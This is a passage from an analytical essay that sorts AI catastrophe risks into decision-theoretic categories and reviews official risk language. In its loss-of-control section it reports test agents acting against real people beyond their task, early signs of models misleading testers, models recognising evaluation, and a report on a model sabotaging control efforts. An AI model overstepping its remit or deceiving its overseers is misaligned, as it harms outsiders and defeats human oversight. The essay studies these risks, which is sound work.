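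Refusing to let AI models answer advanced questions in biology does more harm, and it hinders people trying to cure diseases. Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle could support such a refusal while the probability of catastrophe is unknown, but an official would have to consider the medicines that researchers might fail to find. Giving vetted researchers access to the full model would reduce that loss, though someone would have to vet them well.

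### Loss of control

The statement used here is the one from the discussion of defining catastrophes, with a new date: "Before the end of 2040, an AI system acting against its operators' instructions kills at least ten million people, under the laws and the developers' practices of December 2026."

Until recently, discussion of this danger relied almost entirely on theory, but in 2026 there were some real incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against people outside the test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the agents as models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a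 small number of runs, the agents used it to take "sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". AISI adds that several other organisations had seen agents act during tests in ways their operators had not intended.

These incidents cover the beginning of the path to catastrophe and not the rest of it:

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI agent goes beyond its task | Several organisations have seen this in tests |
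| It acts against outsiders | AISI and OpenAI have both reported cases |
| It misleads the people who test it | Researchers have seen early signs |
| It keeps going when its operators try to stop it for good | No such case among these incidents, and AISI could still pause its tests |
| It gains the means to kill millions of people | Nobody has observed this |
| People fail to contain the harm | Nobody has observed this |

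AISI could calculate how often its agents overstepped by dividing the number of runs in which they did so by the total. That would be a justified probability for the same models doing the same task with the same access, but it would not transfer easily to other systems. These agents had orders to attack something and attacked more than they should have, which is a different failure from an agent with a harmless job turning against the people who assigned it.

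The operators noticed the problem, stopped the tests and improved their security, but the problem arose at an organisation whose job is to study dangerous systems safely. People who are calm about AI can point to the first fact and people who are worried can point to the second, but the incidents should still move both groups in the same direction. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely if later systems will escape control as if they will not. By Bayes's rule, someone who gave escape a 1% probability should move to about 2%, and someone who gave it 20% should move to about 33%. The evidence raises both estimates but does not bring them closer together. Nobody has a good argument for the figure of two either.

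More testing may not settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when people are studying them, according to Transformer's interview with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of how a model will behave outside it. Asked whether researchers would learn to align AI with human aims before it transforms society, Bengio said, "I really don't know." The forecasting tournament and the surveys of researchers add opinions about extinction, but no observed frequencies.

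The classification depends on how detailed a list of outcomes the decision requires. A decision on whether to ban training the largest systems requires only two outcomes, "ten million people die" and "they do not", so the risk counts as Knightian uncertainty. But most decisions that officials and developers face in 2026 concern particular safeguards, such as which tests to require and what access to give an agent. Those decisions require a list of the routes to disaster that a much more capable system might take. Nobody can produce that list, so for those decisions the risk counts as ignorance.

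AISI's response to its own incident is a small example of how to act in such a case. It paused its riskiest cyber tests without first estimating the chance of a disaster. It then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it had resumed most of its testing. These measures would help against failures nobody at AISI has thought of, and AISI can reverse them if they prove unnecessary. They would not be enough for a system that could do irreparable harm during the first test, and no one has a good way to tell in advance which system that would be.

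For a ban on training, an official could turn to maximin, but she would meet the problem of catastrophes on both sides.

### What official ratings say about likelihood

Developers and governments seldom use the categories of decision theory. They use phrases, and the phrases can hide which category they have in mind.

The most common phrase for biological weapons risk is "cannot rule out". In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The International AI Safety Report notes that several developers took similar steps that year for the same reason. The phrase is consistent with any probability above zero, so it is almost useless as an estimate. It makes more sense as a decision rule, under which these companies added safeguards when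 they could not show that a model was harmless.

The phrase also describes what a model can do, not what will happen. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published estimates of AI risk stop at capability. In their view, a capability score is an input to a risk model, along with facts about attackers, targets and the path to harm, and cannot replace the model's result. In the cyber case, too, the chance of a national blackout depends on much more than whether a model can break into a hardened network.

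"Low" looks more like an estimate. In a 2025 report on the danger that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human efforts to control AI, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". A reader might take this to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The difference would determine whether a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.01% is worth taking, though one with a break-even probability of 5% would not be worth taking at either figure. A developer that calls a risk "low" should at least say which probabilities it means to exclude, and on what evidence.

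The NCSC gave both precise and vague estimates in the same season. Its "highly likely" has a fixed range. But in December, Haigh commented on the Astra tests in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. He thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. The NCSC's scale doesn't define "perhaps likely", and "some share" could be 1% or 40%. He may well have been right not to give a precise range, because tests on one artificial network didn't give him enough evidence for one. He also warned readers not to treat the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

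The International AI Safety Report mostly describes whether risks are growing. It says that AI's progress in science has heightened the threat of new biological weapons and that real attackers increasingly use AI in cyberattacks. It also says that current systems lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, though they are improving in relevant ways. That judgement dates from February 2026, before the summer's incidents, but it is compatible with them because agents that overstep in a test are still a long way from escaping human control for good. There can be good evidence that a danger is growing even when nobody can say how large it is. Such evidence helps a government decide whether to review its defences, but not how much to spend on them.

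The European code goes furthest in asking for estimates. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks, its term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. It also asks them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but they can choose the form. A company may give a percentage range and a sum of money, place the risk on a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or simply call it "moderate".

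This flexibility has a benefit. If the code required a percentage for loss of control, companies would supply one, and regulators might treat it as a measurement. But the flexibility also lets a company satisfy the code with a word that has no agreed meaning, and two companies can rate the same danger differently without either being wrong. The code would be more useful if companies also had to state what kind of evidence supports each estimate, such as whether a "moderate" rating is based on 12 test runs on one network or on the opinion of their staff.

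Touzet and colleagues would like regulators to go further and compare developers' risk estimates with limits that society has set beforehand. This may become possible for ordinary cybercrime within a few years, but the other cases would require probabilities that nobody can now justify. Touzet and colleagues draw a partial solution from five older fields, including nuclear power and aviation. They found that the rules in each field combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. For example, a physical barrier can make a particular accident impossible. Such a guarantee would be ideal under Knightian uncertainty because it does not depend on a probability, but Touzet and colleagues accept that developers do not understand current AI models well enough to give one.

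On the evidence available in December 2026, the three cases come out as follows:

| Catastrophe | Category | Main ground | Strongest case for another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted cyberattack cuts off power or water to ten million people for a week | Knightian uncertainty, with bounded uncertainty for the smaller attacks that may precede it | Agencies can count incidents and test models, but nobody knows what share of incidents would grow into a catastrophe | Bounded uncertainty: attacks are frequent, so a longer record and tests on many networks could soon support firm limits |
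| An AI-assisted biological attack kills 100,000 people | Knightian uncertainty | The one randomized trial measured how mid-2025 models helped novices, and nobody knows how many groups would try or how often they would succeed without AI | Ignorance: AI might help someone make a pathogen whose effects nobody has described |
| An AI system acting against its operators' instructions kills ten million people | Ignorance, for choosing between safeguards | People have observed only the first steps, and nobody can list the routes that a far more capable system might take | Knightian uncertainty: a coarse list of outcomes is enough for deciding whether to ban the training of the largest systems |
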